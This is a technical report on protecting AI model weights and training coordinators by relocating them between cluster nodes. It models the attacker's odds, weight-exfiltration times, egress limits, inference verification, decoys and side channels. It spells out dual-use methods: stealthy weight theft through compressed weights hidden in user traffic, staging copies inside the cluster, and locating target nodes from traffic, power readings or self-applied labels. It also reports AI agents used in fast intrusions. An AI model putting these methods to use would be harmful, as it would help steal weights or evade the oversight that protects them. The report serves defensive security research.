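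In the imaginary cluster, rebuilding nodes from clean software would also help. If it removed nine of the ten footholds for good, the chance of the target landing on a compromised node at least once in a year of daily moves would fall from 97% to 31%. Most of that reduction would come from the cleaning, since the chance for a fixed target would also fall, from 1% to 0.1%.

Limiting the number of destinations can also help, but fewer is not always safer. Okhravi and colleagues consider an application that can run on five platforms, three of them vulnerable, and an attacker who wins by controlling it more than half the time. If the application uses all five equally, it spends 60% of its time on vulnerable platforms, so the attacker always wins. If the defender picks two at random and splits the time equally between them, the attacker wins only if both are vulnerable, a 30% chance. Staying on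 a single random platform gives the attacker a 60% chance.

### Attacks that have to start again

Relocation can also interrupt an attack before it finishes. Whether this matters depends on how much progress the attacker loses.

Some attacks don't accumulate progress, so moving the target doesn't set them back. Suppose an intruder on the target's node is waiting for an administrator to log in and expose a password, which has a 1% chance of happening in any hour. Over 100 hours, the intruder has a 63% chance of success. If the operator moves the target every hour and the intruder immediately follows it to the new node, the chance is still 63%, because the chance in each hour doesn't depend on how long the intruder has already waited.

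Other attacks need a minimum amount of time. An attack that takes ten uninterrupted hours will never succeed against a target that moves every eight. Random intervals are less reliable, because some gaps between moves will be long enough for the attack to finish. If moves come at random, with an average of eight hours between them, an attack that needs T hours finishes before the next move with probability e^(−T/8). A ten-hour attack would succeed 29% of the time, and five separate attempts would have an 82% chance of at least one success.

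Connell, Pham and Philip (2018) used and tested this kind of formula in *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses*. An automated attacker took about 28 seconds to scan a network, identify the software on a web server and break in. The defender changed the server's network address at random intervals. With changes every 30 seconds on average, the attacker's success rate over 500 trials fell from 100% to 40%, close to the 39% chance of avoiding a change that the formula gives. Connell and colleagues predicted a lower success rate, 30%, because they also allowed for attacks that begin while the server is unavailable.

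Each address change took almost ten seconds, and legitimate users could reach the server only 74% of the time. When Connell and colleagues weighted availability three times as heavily as security, the best option was to leave the address alone and switch only the web server's software. The experiment changed the server's address without moving the server, so it supports the formula for interruptions more than it supports relocation.

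Many real attacks probably require a minimum amount of time and then some luck. For example, an attacker might need two hours to get established after each move, and then an average of 100 more hours of work to succeed, with the same chance of success in each hour.

| Moves per day | Relocation period | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 102 hours |
| 1 | 24 hours | 110 hours |
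| 3 | 8 hours | 134 hours |
| 6 | 4 hours | 201 hours |
| 9.6 | 2.5 hours | 501 hours |
| 12 | 2 hours | Never |

The first few moves each day achieve little, because most of the benefit comes when the time between moves is only slightly longer than the attacker's set-up time. An operator who can't move that often may get very little protection for the expense. If an attacker cut the set-up time from two hours to ten minutes, moving every 2.5 hours would lose most of its benefit.

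Hobson and colleagues call this requirement timeliness, meaning that the move has to happen after the attacker learns something and before the attacker can use it. They consider poor timing the greatest flaw in existing moving-target techniques. Frequent moves are little evidence that a system is well protected unless the designer knows how fast the attack is.

Evans and colleagues point out that in some attacks, an attacker can automatically send a probe, read the response and launch an exploit, with little more delay than two network round trips. That is too little time to move a server in practice.

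Evans and colleagues think moving the target is most promising against attacks that build up knowledge in pieces. Their example is a four-byte secret that the attacker guesses one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 1,024 guesses. If the defender changes the whole secret after every m guesses, the bytes already found become useless. If P(m) is the chance of finding all four bytes within m guesses, the attacker's chance of success after j rounds of m guesses is 1 − (1 − P(m))^j.

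Researchers have concluded that changing the secret every 50 or 100 guesses is ineffective because the attacker's chance of success quickly passes 90%. The time this takes depends on how fast the attacker can guess. Under the same assumptions, if the secret changes every 100 guesses, the attacker has a 0.9% chance of success after 1,000 guesses and a 90% chance after about 250,000. An attacker can make that many guesses against a web server in minutes or hours. If each guess took an hour, reaching 90% would take more than 28 years.

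A moving-target defense works best against slow attacks with several steps, but only if each move makes the earlier steps useless. Relocation would do that if the intruder had to get through several barriers on each new node.

### Several copies of the weights

The defender's odds are much worse when many nodes hold the same secret. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 nodes each have a complete copy of the weights and an attacker has footholds on ten random nodes. The chance that none of those ten has a copy is 900/1,000 × 899/999 and so on for ten terms, or about 35%. The attacker therefore has about a 65% chance of reaching a copy, whether or not the copies have moved.

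That is the probability at any one moment, but each time the copies move, the attacker gets another chance to access one. If the operator moves all 100 to new random nodes, the probability that the attacker has had access to at least one copy rises to 88%. A second move raises it to 96%.

Splitting each copy across two nodes lowers the attacker's initial odds. If 50 nodes hold one half and 50 hold the other, an attacker with footholds on ten nodes has a 15% chance of reaching both halves at the start. But the attacker can keep one half and wait for the other to land on a compromised node. If there is time to copy the files between moves, the chance of getting both halves rises to 41% after one full reshuffle and 85% after four.

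Connell and colleagues saw a similar effect when they protected six servers instead of one. About every two minutes, each server switched between three kinds of web software, only one of which the attacker could exploit. The attacker broke in during 21% of trials with one server, and broke into at least one server in 86% of trials with six.

If an operator moves the master files but not the inference servers, Hobson and colleagues would call this a failure of coverage. They say a defense has full coverage only if the parts that stay still are not enough for a successful attack and reveal nothing about where the moving parts are. When several parts are equally valuable, leaving one exposed wastes the effort of moving the others.

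Running several coordinators can reduce the risk of tampering if they check one another. Suppose there are three, and workers obey only instructions that at least two of them agree on, much as in the Spire control system. If ten of 1,000 nodes are compromised, the attacker has about a 0.03% chance of controlling two or more coordinators, compared with 1% for a single coordinator. But if all three held the same secret key, the attacker would have about a 3% chance of stealing it. Voting also works only when most machines are sound. In a test by Okhravi and colleagues, where three of five platforms were vulnerable, running three at once with a majority vote raised the attacker's chance of initial control from 60% to 70%.

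### Fixed or random intervals

The operator also has to decide when to move. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this decision as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer, password or other resource. Either player can take control at any time, at a cost, and neither sees when the other does. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving. Relocating a cluster's coordinator to a clean node is like a defender's move in this game, because it removes the attacker until the next successful attack.

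The best timing depends on what the attacker can find out. If the attacker learns nothing about the defender's moves, moving at regular intervals from a random starting time works better than drawing each interval independently from any other distribution with the same average. If the attacker can learn when the defender last moved, regular intervals are a poor choice because the attacker can predict the next move and strike immediately after it. Van Dijk and colleagues show that exponential intervals remove this advantage, because a move is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was.

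An example shows the size of the difference. Suppose each player moves once every eight hours on average and gains control immediately.

| Defender's timing | What the attacker knows | Attacker's share of control |
|---|---|---|
| Every eight hours | Nothing about the last move | 50% on average |
| Every eight hours | Time of the last move | Nearly 100% |
| Exponential, averaging eight hours | Either | 63% |

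An attacker who controls the coordinator's node will usually notice when the coordinator leaves, so there is a strong case for random timing against someone who wants lasting control. But random timing also produces some long gaps between moves, which let a ten-hour attack succeed 29% of the time in the earlier example. An operator could prevent these gaps by limiting the random intervals to a fixed range, such as four to eight hours. The attacker still couldn't predict exactly when the next move would come, and an attack that needed ten uninterrupted hours would fail.

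Van Dijk and colleagues tested a related schedule in which the defender waits a fixed time after each move and then a random time before the next. In their experiments, the defender did better with this schedule than with purely exponential intervals. It would also spare an operator from making two moves in quick succession.

The advice to defenders is to move the target fast enough that the attacker gives up, which works only if the defender's moves take far fewer resources than the attacker's. That is more realistic for a training coordinator than for stored weights, since the operator uses resources on every copy while a patient attacker needs few to wait.

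Van Dijk and colleagues say that FlipIt models an attacker who wants persistent control, not one with a "one-time mission". Stealing weights is a one-time mission, so FlipIt suits it less well than threats that depend on lasting control. The basic game also assumes that attacks work instantly and that the defender's moves are secret. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, describes a variation by Laszka and colleagues in which attacks take time and the attacker can see the defender's moves. Those assumptions fit relocation in a cluster better.

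In other models, the defender incurs a larger penalty for frequent changes. Eldosouky, Saad and Niyato (2016), in *Single Controller Stochastic Games for Optimized Moving Target Defense*, study a wireless base station that switches between short encryption keys, which use less power than long ones but are easier to guess. The penalty depends on how many changes the station makes in a row. In simulations, their method gave the defender a better overall result than choosing at random.

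The operator can also move the target in response to events. Evans and colleagues suggest changing a system after a crash or a suspicious message, because many probing attacks cause crashes. They favour combining such responses with a regular schedule, because a careful attacker may avoid setting off the trigger.

Eldosouky and colleagues require the defender to make each change before the fastest possible attack could finish, regardless of the overhead. An AI company would have to estimate how long that attack would take for each thing it wanted to protect. Stealing a 32-byte key from a node the attacker already controls could take less than a second, which is too fast for any relocation schedule to prevent.

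## How long an attacker needs to hold the node

A large model's weights can be 100 billion times the size of an encryption key, so they take much longer to steal. This is the main reason to hope relocation could protect them, because a move can only interrupt a theft still under way.

To steal weights, an attacker has to reach a node that holds them, copy them, and send them out of the data centre. Sending them out can take months or years, but an attacker who first copies the weights to another machine in the cluster can send them from there. The dwell time, meaning how long the attacker must control the original node, could therefore be a few minutes even if the whole theft takes a year.

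### Reaching the node

An attacker has to reach the target and then find it again after every move, so relocation works less well against intruders who spread quickly. Security companies measure this speed with breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time for criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions an intrusion in which data began leaving the network within four minutes of the break-in.

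In 2026, attackers used AI agents for more of this work. An agent can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack in which Anthropic's Claude Code was used against an Argentine healthcare organisation. An agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defenses blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. In July, another agent completed a full attack on an Amazon decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

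Microsoft has seen the same trend. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that AI has cut the time needed for work after a break-in, such as finding passwords and taking data, from days to minutes. The agents use known methods faster, and neither Microsoft nor CrowdStrike reports new kinds of attack, so barriers that stop the known methods should still work.

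None of these figures comes from an AI cluster, and a decoy is probably easier to break into than a well-defended cluster. The fastest thefts that the security team Unit 42 investigated took longer, at 72 minutes from entry to sending data out. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reports another Unit 42 case, in which AI agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours, which would still fit between daily moves.

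Relocation helps much less against attackers who get established quickly. In the earlier example, the attacker needed two hours to get established after each move, and moving the target every 2.5 hours raised the average time to success from 102 hours to 501. If the attacker needed 12 minutes and 42 seconds, the same schedule would raise the average only from 100 hours to 109. To restore the 501-hour average, the operator would have to move the target about every 16 minutes, or 90 times a day. This weakness matters most for a training coordinator, because an attacker who wants to tamper with the run has nothing large to copy and can act as soon as they control the node.

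The median time between a break-in and its discovery rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Security companies also call this dwell time, but it covers an intruder's whole stay in a network, not the time on one node. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs. Spies are among the most likely to steal model weights, and they can wait for the weights to move to a node they can reach.

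### Sending the weights out

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long the last stage takes. They assume that an attacker already controls an inference server for a public AI service and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker sends the weights out disguised as normal traffic to user accounts that the attacker also controls. The time needed is:

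days = (size × compression ratio) / (output per user per day × accounts × usable share)

The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, and the usable share is the part of the output that can carry stolen data. If the operator has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, the attacker's chance of finishing is:

success = (1 − p)^days

Brown and colleagues apply this to a model of roughly GPT-4's size, which they assume has 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 28.8 trillion bits. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The attacker controls 200,000 of the service's 100 million accounts and can use 10% of what they receive. At the resulting 4.8 billion bits a day, stealing the full weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the attacker could compress the weights to 1/32 of their size, it would take 188 days.

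The time falls sharply when the service also sends out larger kinds of output. The table uses a detection chance of 0.1% a day.

| What each user receives daily | Time at full size | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 4 days | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 99% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |

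A single image a day speeds up the theft more than the assumed compression does, because one image is as large as 500 pages of text. An operator could therefore slow the theft a lot by separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that produce images and sound.

The times in the table depend heavily on assumptions such as the number of accounts the attacker controls. The table uses 200,000, which Brown and colleagues treat as the most an attacker could control without obvious signs. With 2,000 accounts, every time would be 100 times longer.

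The detection chance is even less certain. At 0.1% a day, half of all thefts would still be unnoticed after 693 days. Mandiant's median of 14 days corresponds to a detection chance of about 4.8% a day. At that rate, the compressed text-only theft would have about a 0.01% chance of success, but the compressed theft with images would still succeed 83% of the time. Mandiant's figure covers many easily noticed criminal attacks and leaves out intrusions that nobody found, so the daily chance of detecting a careful thief is probably lower than 4.8%.

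The evidence for 1/32 compression is also thin. Brown and colleagues tested small models after compression and some further training to repair the damage. Before compression, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% on a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. It scored 54.9% at 1.15 bits per parameter, about 1/14 of the usual 16 bits, and 48.4% at 0.58 bits, or 1/28. A seven-billion-parameter model, which received much less repair training, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits.

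Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size leaves 0.5 bits per parameter, fewer than in any of these exam tests. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model changed very little even at 0.1 bits per parameter, but the researchers didn't test whether the compressed model still worked. If a thief could compress the weights only to 1/14, the text-only theft would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time.

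### Egress limits and inference verification

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a server or data centre in a given time. It works however the attacker got in, unless they can disable it or carry the data out by hand. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* calculates that a two-terabyte model would take 2,000 days to leave at one gigabyte a day. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size would reduce that to 63 days.

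The limit on outgoing data has to cover the whole data centre. If each of 10,000 servers were allowed to send out one gigabyte a day, an attacker who controlled them all could remove the 3.6 terabytes in Brown and colleagues' example in under nine hours.

An upload limit also has to leave room for the service's real answers. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a company's best model may generate about as many tokens (words or parts of words) in its lifetime as it has parameters. A token and a parameter each take roughly 16 bits, so the model's total output would be about the size of its weights. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

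Popular models are harder to protect this way. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users would receive three terabytes of text a day, so the service would send out the equivalent of the 3.6-terabyte model every 29 hours. The operator can lower the limit by compressing the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) shrank AI-written text to about a tenth of its size without changing it, and to about 3% by having the model rewrite its answers more briefly. Even at a tenth of its size, the text would total 300 gigabytes a day, while the weights compressed to 1/32 of their size would total only 113 gigabytes. For a service this popular, a cap on volume can't prevent theft unless the operator also restricts how much of the traffic an attacker can use.

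Anthropic already uses egress limits. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls as preliminary and gives no figure for the limit. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it was very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed. The safety standard these controls support doesn't cover state attackers who specifically target the company.

Inference verification reduces the usable share by checking whether the model produced the answers that leave the data centre. A language model normally chooses among likely tokens at random, using a number called a seed. If the operator runs the same model again with the same question and seed, it should produce almost the same answer. The operator records each question, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server rechecks a random sample. Small rounding differences between runs can change a token,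 but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this affected only about 2% of tokens in tests. An attacker who alters answers to carry stolen data has to stay within those small differences or risk detection.

The researchers tested this on four openly available models with up to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, with a false-alarm rate below 1%, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity without exceeding the detection threshold. That would make a theft more than 200 times slower. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one.

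The benefit would be smaller against the attacker in Brown and colleagues' model, who could already use only 10% of the traffic. Reducing that to 0.5% would lengthen the compressed text-only theft from 188 days to 3,750 days and lower its chance of success from 83% to 2%. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure capacity differently.

Verification works only if the checking server and the records are secure, and it doesn't cover data that leaves by routes other than the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues also don't know how much more an attacker could send by choosing questions that allow more varied answers. They tested only text, so it's unclear whether verification would work for images and sound, which allow the fastest theft.

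### Copying the weights inside the cluster first

Suppose an operator moves the weights to a new node every day and a theft takes 188 days. Relocation interrupts the theft 187 times only if the attacker has to send the weights out directly from the node that holds them.

An attacker could instead use the cluster's fast internal network to copy the weights to a second compromised machine. The next table gives the time this would take for the 3.6-terabyte model, calculated from assumed speeds.

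| Speed of copying | Full weights | Weights at 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 72 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 48 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 80 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 3,600 days | 113 days |

The top speed is realistic for one fast link in an AI cluster, and the second is realistic for an ordinary server network. The right-hand column leaves out the time and computing power needed to compress the weights, which Brown and colleagues don't count either. An attacker with a fast link could copy the full weights first and compress them elsewhere. An attacker who used only 1% of the fast link's capacity to avoid attention would still finish in two hours.

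After that, the attacker can send the weights out from the second machine if it has a route to the internet. Moving the originals no longer affects the theft, but the egress limit still slows it because the limit also applies to the stolen copy. At one gigabyte a day, sending out the compressed weights takes 113 days.

The operator can look for the hidden copy, since several terabytes of unexplained data on a node's disks should stand out. Regularly rebuilding every node from clean software would delete such copies and remove the attacker's footholds.

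Detecting the intruder may not prevent the copying. In September 2026, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group, took 19 minutes on average to detect an attack run largely by AI agents, according to Columbus. Its first response took 19 hours, and containing the attack took another nine. A large AI company should react faster, but an attacker with a 10-gigabit link would need only 48 minutes to copy the weights.

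Relocation could interrupt a slow theft if the operator also limited transfers inside the cluster. Brown and colleagues suggest such limits but didn't test them. Redwood Research proposes an inner data centre for the weights, a middle one for approved researchers and an outer one for users, with upload limits between them. These limits would keep stolen weights from reaching a less protected part of the network, but the operator would also need a transfer limit on each node to prevent copying between nodes in the inner data centre.

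Such a limit is more practical for inference than for training. An inference node receives a lot of data when it loads the model, but afterwards it mostly sends out answers, which are small if they are text. The operator could therefore let data in quickly but out slowly. If a copy of the model spans two nodes, they must exchange intermediate results at high speed, so the operator would have to treat the pair as one unit. A strict limit would stop a training run, because its nodes exchange data constantly.

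The limit would also have to be very low. At 100 megabits a second, copying the full weights takes 80 hours, so daily moves would interrupt it, but an attacker who had already compressed the weights could copy them in 2.5 hours, without interruption. An interrupted attacker could keep the pieces already copied and continue when the weights next came within reach, with the odds calculated earlier for scattered days. The operator could try to make old pieces useless by repeatedly transforming the weights, although Brown and colleagues found a way for an attacker to begin undoing one such method.

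Relocation conflicts with these limits. To move 3.6 terabytes between nodes in an hour, the operator needs a connection of eight gigabits per second out of the node that holds the weights, and an attacker could use the same connection to copy them just as quickly. The operator could instead load each new node from a central store and erase the old one, so that inference nodes never have to send weights. But the store would need fast connections to every node that might come next, which would make it a more attractive target than the nodes it supplies.

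## Choosing the next node and keeping it secret

Relocating a secret means picking a new node, sending the secret there and letting the right machines find it. The odds calculated earlier apply if all 1,000 nodes are equally likely to be chosen and the attacker can't see which one was. A real cluster usually has far fewer suitable nodes, and the choice can leak in several ways.

### How many nodes are eligible

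Orchestrators don't normally place work at random. Kubernetes first rules out nodes that can't run a job, such as those with too little free memory. It then scores the remaining nodes and picks the highest-scoring one, using chance only to break ties. An attacker who knows the scoring rules and which nodes are busy could often predict the result. If an operator deletes a service and lets Kubernetes start it again, the service may return to the node it left.

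To relocate at random, the operator has to replace the scoring step with a random draw among the eligible nodes. The draw needs a cryptographic random number generator, whose past outputs don't help anyone predict later ones. An ordinary generator seeded with the time of day isn't safe, because an attacker who knows roughly when it started can reproduce its outputs.

The number of eligible nodes limits how unpredictable the draw can be, and halving that number removes one bit of unpredictability. The table is based on three assumptions: 20% of nodes have spare capacity, half of those have the right hardware, and the operator keeps about 10% of the eight-node groups free.

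| Eligible destinations | Number | Bits | Chance that one guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any node | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| Nodes with spare capacity | 200 | 7.6 | 0.5% |
| Nodes with spare capacity and the right hardware | 100 | 6.6 | 1% |
| Any group of eight adjacent nodes | 125 | 7.0 | 0.8% |
| Free groups of eight adjacent nodes | 12 | 3.6 | 8% |

The last two rows apply to large models and training jobs, which need nodes close together on the network. *MonkeyTree* (2026) explains that a training job inside one rack sends no traffic beyond that rack's switch, while a job spread over several racks shares the network's central links with other jobs. Placing the nodes at random across the cluster would therefore slow down the job and the others sharing those links.

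Whole groups are rarely free by chance. If each node were free half the time, independently of the others, only one group in 256 would be completely free at any moment. A cluster with 125 groups would have none available 61% of the time. The operator would have to keep some groups idle, which wastes expensive accelerators, or move other jobs out of the way first. *MonkeyTree* moves jobs in this way to reduce congestion. But an intruder who can see which groups are idle knows where the model might go next.

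Unequal odds weaken the draw further. If the operator's software picks one node half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other 999, the entropy, or average unpredictability, is still about six bits, the same as for an even choice among 63 nodes. But an attacker who always guesses the most likely node is right half the time. The probability of that node being chosen is therefore a better measure of safety than entropy.

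An attacker may also be able to make a compromised node more likely to be chosen. Kubernetes lets operators reserve nodes for sensitive work by labeling them. *KEP-279*, a Kubernetes design proposal, describes how a compromised node could give itself such a label and attract a program that handles customers' personal data or uses a company's website keys. In a cluster of 1,000 nodes, that could raise the attacker's chance of receiving the secret from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

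The proposal would stop nodes from setting most of these labels on themselves. Kubernetes' *Assigning Pods to Nodes* recommends a reserved prefix for labels that control where sensitive work runs, and a setting that prevents nodes from adding labels with that prefix. This protection is more important when an operator relocates secrets, because every move gives a compromised node another chance to have the secret placed on it.

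### Helping legitimate users find the new node

After a move, the machines that use the secret have to find it again. *Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses* (Green, MacFarland and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "mapping system" for whatever tells them where to go. The paper lists seven properties that a network-based moving-target defense needs, and the right-hand column of the table applies them to a relocated training coordinator.

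| Property | Requirement | Training coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Nobody without current permission can guess the next location | Achievable with a random draw |
| Vastness | There are too many locations to search | Not achievable with 1,000 nodes |
| Periodicity | Moves are frequent enough to make old knowledge useless | Depends on the speed of the attack |
| Uniqueness | Each user has a separate permission that others can't share | Achievable with a credential for each worker |
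| Availability | Permitted users can always reach the target | Difficult during a move |
| Revocability | The operator can withdraw one permission without affecting others | Achievable with separate credentials |
| Distinguishability | The operator can tell trustworthy users from untrustworthy ones | Not achievable if an intruder controls a trusted worker |

Moving between nodes gives an attacker far fewer places to search than changing network addresses does. A standard block of IPv6 internet addresses is so large that an attacker checking a billion a second would need more than 500 years to try them all, and no cluster has that many nodes. Green and colleagues accept a smaller space if the defender can detect and block searches, even when the attacker spreads a search over many machines. A cluster operator would have to rely on that detection.

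Green and colleagues judged four published systems by these properties. Three failed to specify or evaluate at least one property, and none of those three addressed availability. The exception was an earlier design by members of the same team, so the list of properties may favour concerns they had already dealt with.

In that design, a directory gives each user a different address that works for only about five seconds. A gateway forwards users who connect in time and sends everyone else to a dead end or a decoy. A cluster operator could use a similar gateway to hide the coordinator's node from the workers. However, the gateway would know the real location, and the design can't detect an automated attacker who requests an address and uses it immediately. An intruder on a worker node could do this with the worker's credentials.

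Another of the four systems, MT6D, doesn't need a directory. Each end of a connection calculates the next address from a shared key and the current time. In one experiment, the address changed every ten seconds. If all the workers in a training run shared one key, an intruder who stole it from any worker could calculate every later address until the operator replaced the key everywhere. Giving each worker its own key would avoid this, but the coordinator would then need a different address for each worker.

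### How the location leaks

An intruder may be able to use access logs, instead of the directory, to find the node holding the secret. These logs record which machines connect to the node, and many employees and programs may be able to read them. The operator can leave the node out of the general logs, but will then have less evidence if someone attacks it.

Anyone monitoring the network's load could also notice the move itself, because the 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier example takes 48 minutes to transfer at full speed over a 10-gigabit link. To hide the real destination among ten nodes, the operator could send the same amount of meaningless data to each of the other nine, but each move would then produce 36 terabytes of traffic. A 32-byte key is much easier to hide in ordinary traffic.

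A training job's network traffic still reveals its layout after the move. Accelerators exchange data in bursts at the end of each training step. Those that do the same work in different copies of the model have nearly identical bursts, while those handling successive layers have similar bursts slightly later. Cloud companies already use these patterns to diagnose network faults without looking inside customers' jobs. In production, this kind of analysis has identified training jobs and the groups within them with up to 100% accuracy. A coordinator may be even easier to recognise because it communicates with every worker in the run.

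How much an intruder can learn this way depends on what they control. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), standard tools can often capture and analyse traffic between nodes when the cluster uses RoCE v2, a common way of sending data directly between machines' memories over Ethernet. An intruder on one worker would normally see only that worker's connections, but one controlling a switch or the monitoring system could see many more. The operator should therefore protect traffic records about as carefully as the directory.

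Encryption hides the contents of messages but not their timing or size. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines how encrypted traffic can help an observer identify which language model is answering. One test ran the same prompt 100 times on each of ten models to compare the timing of their response packets. An intruder could use such differences to look for the nodes serving a company's most valuable model. Sending packets at a fixed rate would hide some of the differences but slow down answers or use extra bandwidth.

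Electrical current can reveal a node's role to someone without network access. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power supply and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. They developed the method to help inspectors check compliance with AI agreements, and an attacker would need physical access to use it.

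Reading the chip's own sensors doesn't require a probe. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Tajdari that used such readings to identify hidden training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU. Operators often collect these readings centrally to detect faults, so an intruder in the monitoring system might be able to see them for the whole cluster.

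A similar method with 97% accuracy wouldn't be enough on its own to find the one node in 1,000 that runs the key server. If it recognised that node but also wrongly flagged 3% of the others, the attacker would have about 31 nodes to search instead of 1,000, which reduces the uncertainty from about ten bits to five. Combining it with an equally accurate method that made unrelated mistakes would leave only about one ordinary node alongside the right one.

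An intruder already on a node may be able to recognise what else is running there. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found that programs leave recognisable traces on the links between a machine's GPUs, in one case across separate virtual machines. An attacker waiting on a shared node could use such traces to detect that the target has arrived. An operator can avoid this leak by never letting untrusted programs share the node.

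An operator can easily overestimate the benefit of combining defenses, because one leak can reveal several facts at once. In *A Framework for Moving Target Defense Quantification*, Connell, Albanese and Venkatesan (2017) estimate the chance that an attacker still learns each fact needed for an attack, then multiply those chances. They point out that multiplying is valid only if the facts are independent. Suppose relocation leaves the attacker a 10% chance of knowing the right node, and address changes leave a 10% chance of knowing its address. The chance of knowing both is 1% if the attacker has to learn them separately, but it stays at 10% if one look at the directory reveals both, in which case the second defense adds nothing.

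### Decoy nodes

Decoys can make a small set of nodes look larger, as in Hyder and Ismail's experiment. Clark, Sun and Poovendran (2013), in *Effectiveness of IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Moving Target Defense*, studied decoys that also change their network addresses.

They simulated a network with one real node and 99 decoys. The real node answered a probe in 100 milliseconds on average, and the decoys took 120 to 200 milliseconds because they ran on limited hardware. Response times vary, so the attacker has to probe a node repeatedly before deciding whether it is real. The average time to find the real node is:

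time = 1/μ + k/λ

Here μ is the rate at which the attacker begins examining any given node, k is the number of answers needed to recognise the real node, and λ is the rate at which it answers. With the most convincing decoys, the attacker took about 14 seconds to decide whether each node was real.

Adding decoys gave the defender more time. Even with the fastest scanning, the attacker had only a 10% chance of finding the real node before the next address change in a network of 1,000 nodes, and a 1% chance in a network of 10,000. Address changes break existing connections, so the best policy is to wait until the real node has none, unless the attacker is scanning fast enough to justify interrupting users. A training coordinator has open connections almost all the time, so its operator could rarely change its address without breaking some.

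Clark and colleagues also require every node to change address at the same time. If only the decoys changed, the attacker could recognise the real node by its stable address. Relocation has a similar problem, because a moving secret would stand out if the decoys never restarted. To prevent this, the operator could restart all the candidates together whenever the secret moves.

The model assumes that decoys hold no information about the real node's location and that legitimate users have it. An intruder on a worker node can follow the worker's connections to the coordinator, so decoys offer little protection against this intruder. They are more useful for detection, since ordinary programs don't need to contact them.

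Decoys for a key server or coordinator can be cheap virtual machines. A convincing decoy inference node would need realistic traffic and power use, and probably real accelerators. At the earlier price of $3 per accelerator-hour, a decoy with eight accelerators would cost about $210,000 a year.

### The orchestrator as a fixed target

The main structural objection to relocation, which also applied to Debroy and colleagues' network controller, is that the system performing the moves tracks every location. An attacker who controls this orchestrator can learn those locations and order a move to a compromised node, and the order could look routine. The orchestrator, which usually stays in place, may then be the most valuable target.

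*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a controller that regularly deletes AI services in Kubernetes and starts clean copies, either on a schedule or after an alarm. Each restart clears the service's memory and gives it a new network address. Sheriff and colleagues acknowledge that the design relies on a secure Kubernetes control plane, the central software that manages the cluster. They also list ways to attack the controller itself, including malicious rotation rules and excessive permissions that could help an attacker take over the cluster. They leave formal measurement of the security gain to future work, so it is unclear whether the gain outweighs these risks.

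Added risk at the orchestrator could offset most of the benefit of relocation. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance per year of stealing a secret through its node and an independent 2% chance of stealing it through the orchestrator, so the chance of theft by either route is 6.9%. If relocation halves the node risk to 2.5% but the new relocation software doubles the orchestrator risk to 4%, the total falls only to 6.4%. Even if relocation eliminated the node risk, the 4% risk at the orchestrator would remain.

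Attackers can already target a cluster's orchestrator, but relocation may give it new power over secrets that previously stayed on one machine under separate management. An operator who relocates a key server should therefore not let the general job scheduler move it.

Least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs, can limit the damage. Kubernetes' *KEP-1314* applies this principle to nodes, which should reach only the resources their own workloads require. For relocation, one program could choose the destination without access to the secret. A separate server could release the secret only after attestation, a check of a signed hardware report on what the destination is running. An attacker who controlled the first program could still choose the destination, but would need a compromised node that passed the check to get the secret.

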